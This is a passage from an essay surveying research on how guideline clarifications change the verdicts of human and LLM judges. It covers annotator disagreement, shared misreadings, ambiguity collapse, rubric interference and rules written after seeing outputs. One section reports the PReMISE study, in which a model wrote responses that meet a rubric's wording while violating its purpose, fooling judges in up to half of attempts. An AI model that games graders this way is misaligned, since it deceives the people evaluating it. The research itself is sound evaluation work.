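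Vagueness that no wording removes is harder to demonstrate, because someone can always propose one more rule. A limit of 200 words would settle whether an answer is too long, but it would also fail some answers that needed the extra words. An exception for those answers would require judges to decide which words were needed. A rule can settle any single case, but the next batch of outputs will contain new borderline cases. Disagreement would support this reading if it stayed near the boundary as the rules improved and judges on both sides called the cases arguable. The HealthBench physicians did disagree most about answers of middling quality, but Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the same physicians' verdicts, so part of that pattern follows from the measure itself.

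Different values are a good explanation for disagreement when each judge is self-consistent, leans the same way on many items, and can explain why, as with the mental health specialists who had different clinical philosophies. Consistency alone doesn't establish this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one judge may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. All three will repeat their verdicts reliably, but a better definition might still bring them to agree. Telling this apart from a difference in values requires asking judges how they understand the criterion.

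Ghafouri and colleagues focus mainly on judges who have no settled preference. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which a person had rated an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. These proportions don't show how common either problem is, because the cases were selected for their inconsistency. Inattention could also produce the same scores.

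Wording can also sway such judges. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, a person's ratings of two requests that the researchers considered equivalent differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

Inconsistency of this kind may not cancel out when labels are combined. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the noise is biased towards leniency. The scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

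### Does refining the guidelines remove the ambiguity?

Some researchers claim that a round of guideline revision ensures that any remaining disagreement reflects the difficulty of the task and not inconsistent interpretation of the rules. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim about a benchmark of seven labelling tasks. Ten professional annotators labelled about 50 samples per task and asked questions about the rules. The researchers answered the questions and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then independently labelled each of 1,500 samples.

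Their main evidence is that all five annotators gave different labels in only about 1% of cases. They argue that unclear guidelines would have scattered the labels much more widely. But unclear guidelines rarely have five readings. If every sample had exactly two reasonable labels and annotators were equally likely to choose either, 62.5% of samples would split three to two, and none would receive five different labels. The test can rule out random labelling in a task with many categories, but nobody had suggested that the labelling was random.

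A five-way split is impossible in three of the seven tasks, because one has only two categories and two have three. Yet one of the three-category tasks has a reported "no agreement" rate of 1.1%. The "no agreement" figure must therefore include samples with no single most popular label, such as a split of two, two and one, so it doesn't consistently measure the five-way splits on which the argument is based.

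The paper's own example also counts against its claim. Annotators had to classify a payment to a tea house. Three chose "Food & Dining", which includes beverages under the guidelines, and two chose "Culture & Leisure", which includes bars and rooms for chess and cards. Ke and colleagues attribute the split to the inherent ambiguity of a business that is both, but the categories overlap because of how the guidelines define them, and a rule giving one category precedence would settle the case. Elsewhere they acknowledge that guidelines can be ambiguous and can hardly cover every sample.

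A pilot of 50 samples is also too small to reveal most of the gaps. If one sample in 100 involves a business like the tea house, the pilot has a 60% chance of including none (0.99<sup>50</sup>). The full 1,500 samples would contain about 15 such samples.

Some of the remaining disagreement may well be genuine, particularly in classifying social media texts, where at least four annotators agreed on only 45% of samples. But Ke and colleagues didn't compare agreement before and after the revision or ask annotators to repeat or review their labels, so their results can't separate ambiguity from mistakes or differences of opinion. A direct test would be to add a rule for which category takes precedence when a business fits two, and see whether the three-to-two splits disappear among new annotators who receive it.

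## How a clarification can bias the verdicts

A clarification can make judges agree more often while making their verdicts less accurate. Suppose several judges label answers as acceptable or unacceptable for someone who intends one particular reading of the rubric. Before the clarification, each judge independently misreads the rubric on 10% of the answers, and a misreading always calls for the opposite verdict. Whichever reading they use, each judge also applies it incorrectly 10% of the time. A verdict is wrong if exactly one of these errors occurs, because two errors cancel out. So 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of verdicts are wrong, and two judges disagree on 2 × 0.18 × 0.82 = 29.5% of answers.

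A clarification then gives all the judges the same reading, which is wrong for 15% of the answers. They still misapply their reading to 10% of answers. They now disagree on only 18% of answers, but each judge is wrong on 22% (0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.10).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges disagree | 29.5% | 18% |
| One judge is right | 82% | 78% |
| A majority of three judges is right | 91% | 83% |
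| Two judges agree on a verdict and it is wrong (share of agreed verdicts) | 5% | 16% |

If you estimate the judges' error rate from the residual disagreement, you still get 10%, less than half the true figure.

Disagreement would fall to 18% however often the shared reading was wrong. A single judge becomes more accurate only if the shared reading is wrong for fewer than 10% of answers, which is how often judges misread the rubric on their own. A shared misreading reduces the accuracy of majority votes more, because voting partly cancels out only independent misreadings. A large enough panel would have been right almost every time before the clarification, but afterwards no panel can be right more than about 85% of the time.

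### LLM judges that already share a reading

LLM judges can agree on something other than what people care about before anyone clarifies the rubric. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five LLM judges with human raters on 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated each answer. These are the average correlations between two raters:

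| Quality | Two people | Two LLM judges | An LLM judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

The LLM judges agreed with each other on linguistic acceptability as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% as much. For hallucinations, the figure was 66%. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which depends on constraints that a judge can verify. When judges chose the better of two answers to a separate set of health questions, kappa was 0.445 between LLM judges and 0.128 between LLM judges and people.

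Averaging the ratings of more LLM judges increased their agreement with people's ratings. On linguistic acceptability, one person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.43 with the average of the other two people. The equivalent correlation was about 0.25 for one LLM judge and 0.38 for the average of five. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolated to an unlimited number of similar judges and got about 0.40. They conclude that no panel of these judges would match a single person on either linguistic acceptability or hallucinations. The gap for hallucinations is small, with an extrapolated limit of about 0.43 against 0.44 for a person.

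The study didn't test a clarification, and its results don't show whether the models read the criteria differently from people or miss things that people notice. Either way, low disagreement among LLM judges is weak evidence that the rubric is clear.

### Choosing one reading where several are legitimate

In the worked example, somebody wants a particular reading, but rubrics often contain words such as "harmful" or "biased" that have several legitimate readings, and nobody may have chosen between them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls it *ambiguity collapse* when a model settles on one meaning of such a word and bypasses the discussion that people would normally have about it. One of the paper's examples is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes-or-no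 answer doesn't show this to the people who have to decide which books to keep.

The writer of a clarification can bias the verdicts by choosing one side of a disagreement about what a word means. If "unbiased" is clarified to mean "treats all groups identically", judges will probably agree more. But some judges may think that fairness sometimes requires paying attention to differences between groups, and their earlier verdicts will now look like mistakes.

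He and colleagues rewrote rules for AI behaviour until simulated readers agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this treats disagreement as noise. When judge models applied a rule about humanity's benefit, they disagreed in 85% of scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule leaves open a moral question on which reasonable people differ. They would be more worried if all the models had agreed, since that would make one contestable answer look like the only one.

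Their argument is conceptual, and they run no experiment of their own. Disagreement between models is weak evidence that a question is contested, because models also disagree when they make mistakes. Asking people to apply the rule and explain their verdicts would be a better test. Still, their point about agreement applies to any rubric with contested terms. A fall in disagreement shows that judges adopted a reading, but not that anyone was entitled to choose it for them.

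### Criteria that are easy to check

People often clarify a vague criterion by replacing it with something a judge can look for. If "trustworthy" becomes "cites a source", judges will agree to pass an answer with an invented citation and fail a careful answer without one.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a response can satisfy the wording of a criterion while violating its purpose. For each criterion, one model made 500 attempts to write such a response, and a second model scored the results from 0 to 10. A third model decided whether the responses that scored 7 or more were genuine. One criterion required a response to derive all its claims from reported evidence. A response can appear to do this by using citations and technical vocabulary, even if its claims have no real support.

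These attempts succeeded 46% of the time against the researchers' own rubric of 20 specific criteria, and 33% of the time against a rubric with four general ones. Roy and colleagues think this is because a specific criterion gives an attacker a precise target. That may be part of the reason, but the highest rate, 52%, was against a rubric with only about three quite general criteria. The third model was also imperfect. People who reviewed a sample agreed that 16 of the 22 responses it had flagged were exploits.

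The danger is smaller in a re-judging experiment, because nobody rewrites the outputs to exploit the new wording, but it grows if a developer later trains a model on the clarified rubric. Roy and colleagues reduced the success rate to 36% by adding safeguards to the criteria, such as descriptions of what judges should not reward, and to 30% with a stronger version. Agreement between judges (alpha) fell from 0.531 to 0.519 with the first version and 0.488 with the stronger one, so someone who revised the rubric only to raise agreement would have rejected both improvements.

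### Examples that become part of the rule

Examples can narrow a criterion even if its wording stays broad. Suppose a guideline illustrates "unsafe medical advice" with two answers about overdoses. Judges may start looking for overdoses and pass an answer that tells someone with diabetes to skip their insulin.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, call this influence *instruction bias*. They studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks and found that the examples in the instructions often followed recognisable patterns, which crowdworkers then reproduced in the items they wrote. Tests made from such items can overestimate how well a model performs. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because the crowdworkers were writing items, and it is easier to copy an example when writing something than when assessing it.

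Choosing examples on which judges agree can also pass on a misreading they share. Han and Kim took their examples from outputs on which all five LLM judges agreed. These examples are probably clear to those judges, but if all five had misunderstood a clause, the examples would have confirmed the misunderstanding.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest relying on examples even more, by asking a judge whether a new case is more like one that was allowed or one that was prohibited, as courts do with precedents. This avoids committing to an abstract definition, but gives whoever picks the examples more influence over the result. One way to measure that influence is to write two sets of examples for the same rule and randomly assign each judge to one set. If the two groups give different verdicts, the examples add something the rule doesn't contain.

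### Clauses that affect one another

Chen, Han and colleagues' survey of rubric research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), makes independent criteria part of its definition of a rubric. LLM judges don't always treat criteria as independent. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the verdicts models give when they see one criterion at a time with those they give when they see the whole list, and calls the differences *rubric interference*.

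On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 89% of clauses, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. The second figure mostly follows from the first. If each verdict has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, nine verdicts will all stay the same about 34% of the time (0.887<sup>9</sup>). When models repeated an evaluation, their verdicts matched at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the disagreement.

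The order of the clauses can also affect the verdicts. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with answers scored from 0 to 4 on each clause, Qwen3-14B gave only 26% of answers the same score on every clause after the clauses were shuffled. Rewriting one clause, or splitting it in two, could therefore change the verdicts on other clauses.

It is less clear that interference makes verdicts worse. When four models judged all the HealthBench clauses together, two agreed with GPT-4.1 more and two agreed less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports little difference in accuracy. One judge got 70.4% of HealthBench verdicts right when it saw the clauses separately and 70.9% when it saw them together. On a set of chemistry answers, the difference ranged from −0.9 to +2.2 points for three judges, and every interval included zero. Huynh and colleagues did find large gains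 from separate calls, but with older models.

The interference paper proposes training a judge to give the same verdicts on a full list as on single clauses. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of ResearchQA answers with identical scores from 22% to 59%. But on HealthBench, the model's agreement with GPT-4.1 on full lists fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. The training makes a judge more consistent with itself, but any mistakes it makes on single clauses carry over to the full list.

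The simplest way to avoid interference between clauses in a re-judging experiment is to judge each clause in a separate call, though this takes many calls when the rubric is long. An option that needs fewer calls is to compare verdicts on the unedited clauses before and after the clarification. If those verdicts change more than they do when the judge is rerun with the original rubric, interference is probably affecting verdicts on the edited clauses as well.

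### Scores that depend on the form of the rubric

An edit that clarifies nothing can change an LLM judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested this by reversing the numbers on a rubric's scale but keeping the description of each level, so that the best answers might get a 1 instead of a 5. After the scores were converted back, their agreement with the original scores was never higher than when the same judge repeated the task, across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. The size of the effect varied, but every judge was affected to some extent. When a clarification also changes the layout or the scale, it is therefore worth including a placebo edit, which makes the same change without clarifying anything.

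Some judges have the opposite problem and often keep their verdicts when the meaning of the rubric changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed criteria from HealthBench without changing the answers. A judge that follows the rubric should reverse its verdict every time. Their judge, the small and fairly old Qwen2.5-7B, did so for only 17% of answers written by one model and 32% of answers written by another. A judge choosing at random would have reversed about half its verdicts. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand. With a judge like this, unchanged verdicts after a clarification don't show that the original rubric was clear.

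Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers that predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance from the text of a criterion, without the answer. This could be because certain phrases push the judge towards a verdict, or because some criteria are harder to meet. For example, an answer is more likely to mention seeing a doctor than to give the right dose of a drug. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a cause. Running the same classifiers on physicians' verdicts would help separate the two explanations, because difficulty should make those verdicts predictable too.

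### Rules written after seeing the outputs

Suppose Anna and Ben compare answers from two chatbots, A and B, to 100 questions. They agree on 70 questions, and each chatbot wins 35 of those. On the other 30, A's answer is more thorough 24 times and B's is more thorough 6 times. A wins 59–41 under a rule that favours thoroughness, while B wins by the same margin under a rule that favours brevity. Either rule settles all 30 disputes, so Anna and Ben would agree on every question whichever one they used.

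Whoever writes the clarification after seeing these answers can decide which chatbot wins, perhaps without intending to. A team that has spent months on chatbot A may sincerely believe that "helpful" means long answers like A's. Criteria drift adds to the problem, because people's idea of a good answer depends partly on the answers they have seen. The change to the instructions need not be large. When Malaviya and colleagues added user profiles, a different model won under LLM judges even though the answers stayed the same.

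Hiding the chatbots' names helps a little, but people who know a system well can often recognise its style. It is safer to write the clarification using answers from a third system and only then apply it to A and B, but the third system may not produce the kinds of answers that caused the original disputes.

### When imposing a reading is the purpose

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) argue that dataset creators should choose at the start between *descriptive* guidelines, under which annotators give their own views, and *prescriptive* guidelines, under which annotators consistently apply one view even if they disagree with it.

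They illustrated the difference by having three groups label the same tweets as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.2 among people who gave their own opinion and nearly 0.8 among people who had detailed guidelines. The third group, which was asked whether the tweets met the criteria for hate speech but didn't get the guidelines, agreed as little as the first.

This is a good defence of many clarifications. If a company has decided what its assistant may say about medicines, the guidelines should replace Anna and Ben's personal readings with the company's policy. The senior lawyers in the document review studies had the same kind of authority. But if the company wants to learn which answers its users prefer, the same guidelines would remove the information it is trying to collect.

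The defence depends on someone having the right to choose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that when courts and similar institutions settle what a word means, identifiable people have to give reasons that others can challenge. An LLM that rewrites a disputed clause has no such authority unless the task owner reviews and adopts its wording. That authority is also harder to claim for a term like "biased" when the verdicts affect people who had no part in writing the rubric.

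Even when someone has the right to choose how the instructions are read, the judges may not apply that reading as intended. Webber's students, for example, came to agree with each other but not fully with the senior lawyer. The right to choose a reading also does not justify effects that nobody chose, such as those caused by clause order or unrepresentative examples.

### Checks and their costs

The most direct check is for the task owner to settle each disputed clause before the second round, then judge a sample of outputs without seeing anyone else's verdicts. The sample includes some outputs on which the judges agree. In the worked example, 16% of the agreed verdicts are wrong after the clarification, so an owner who checks 50 of them will find about 8 errors, compared with fewer than 1 if the judges had the right reading and only made independent mistakes. But if the shared reading were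 wrong for only 2% of answers, the owner would find 1 or 2 errors in 50, which could easily be due to chance.

The owner's time is often the scarcest resource in the project, and owners aren't perfectly consistent. Grossman, for example, reversed her own verdicts. Asking the owner to judge some outputs twice shows how far their answers can be trusted.

If the owner isn't available, a small set of human labels can help to decide between readings. Roy and colleagues did something similar with whole criteria. They started with 1,000 pairs of responses from each of four datasets, in which one response had been preferred. They kept a criterion only if the preferred response scored higher on it often enough, and tested the resulting rubric on 3,000 other pairs. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 chose the preferred response:

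| Dataset | No rubric | Original rubric | Selected criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 63.0% | 61.5% | 63.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.3% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Arena-Expert | 56.9% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 82.0% | 73.4% | 82.7% |
| Average | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% |

The selected criteria raised average accuracy by 3.4 points, but about 70% of that gain came from UltraFeedback, where the preferences come from an AI model rather than people. On the other three datasets, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The judge was almost as accurate with no rubric, and the difference from its accuracy with the selected criteria was within the margin of error on every dataset. Although the selected criteria brought verdicts closer to the labels, judges agreed with each other less, with alpha falling from 0.531 to 0.499.

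Choosing between two readings of one clause should take far fewer labels, because only outputs whose verdict depends on the reading are informative. If 15% of outputs are like this, 100 random labels will include about 15 useful ones, so it takes less work to find those outputs first and label only them. If each of the 15 labels has a 90% chance of being right, the majority will almost certainly favour the correct reading. If the chance is only 60%, the majority will favour it about 79% of the time. The labellers also need to know what the task owner wanted, or their votes will just select the more popular reading.

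A third option is to try several clarifications. Testing paraphrases of the same reading shows whether the wording affects the verdicts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation process in which a model applies several paraphrases of a policy and sends a case to people if the verdicts differ. This could send many cases to people. When Roy and colleagues had a judge score responses under five paraphrases of each criterion, the average rank correlation between the results was only about 0.60 for their original rubric.

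Repeating the judging with clarifications that interpret the instructions differently tests whether the conclusion depends on the interpretation. In the two-chatbot example, an honest report would give both results, 59–41 and 41–59, and say that the winner depends on how much thoroughness counts. Each version requires another round of judging with new human judges. Agreement across versions also won't reveal a misreading they all share, which is a real risk if one model writes them all.

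Finally, when testing the clarification on fresh outputs, the experimenter can include some from a system whose answers weren't used to write it, to see whether the new rule happens to suit one system's style. Fresh outputs alone won't show whether the judges share a misreading. In the worked example, the judges would disagree on about 18% of fresh answers too, and their reading would still be wrong for 15% of them, so the task owner also has to label some.
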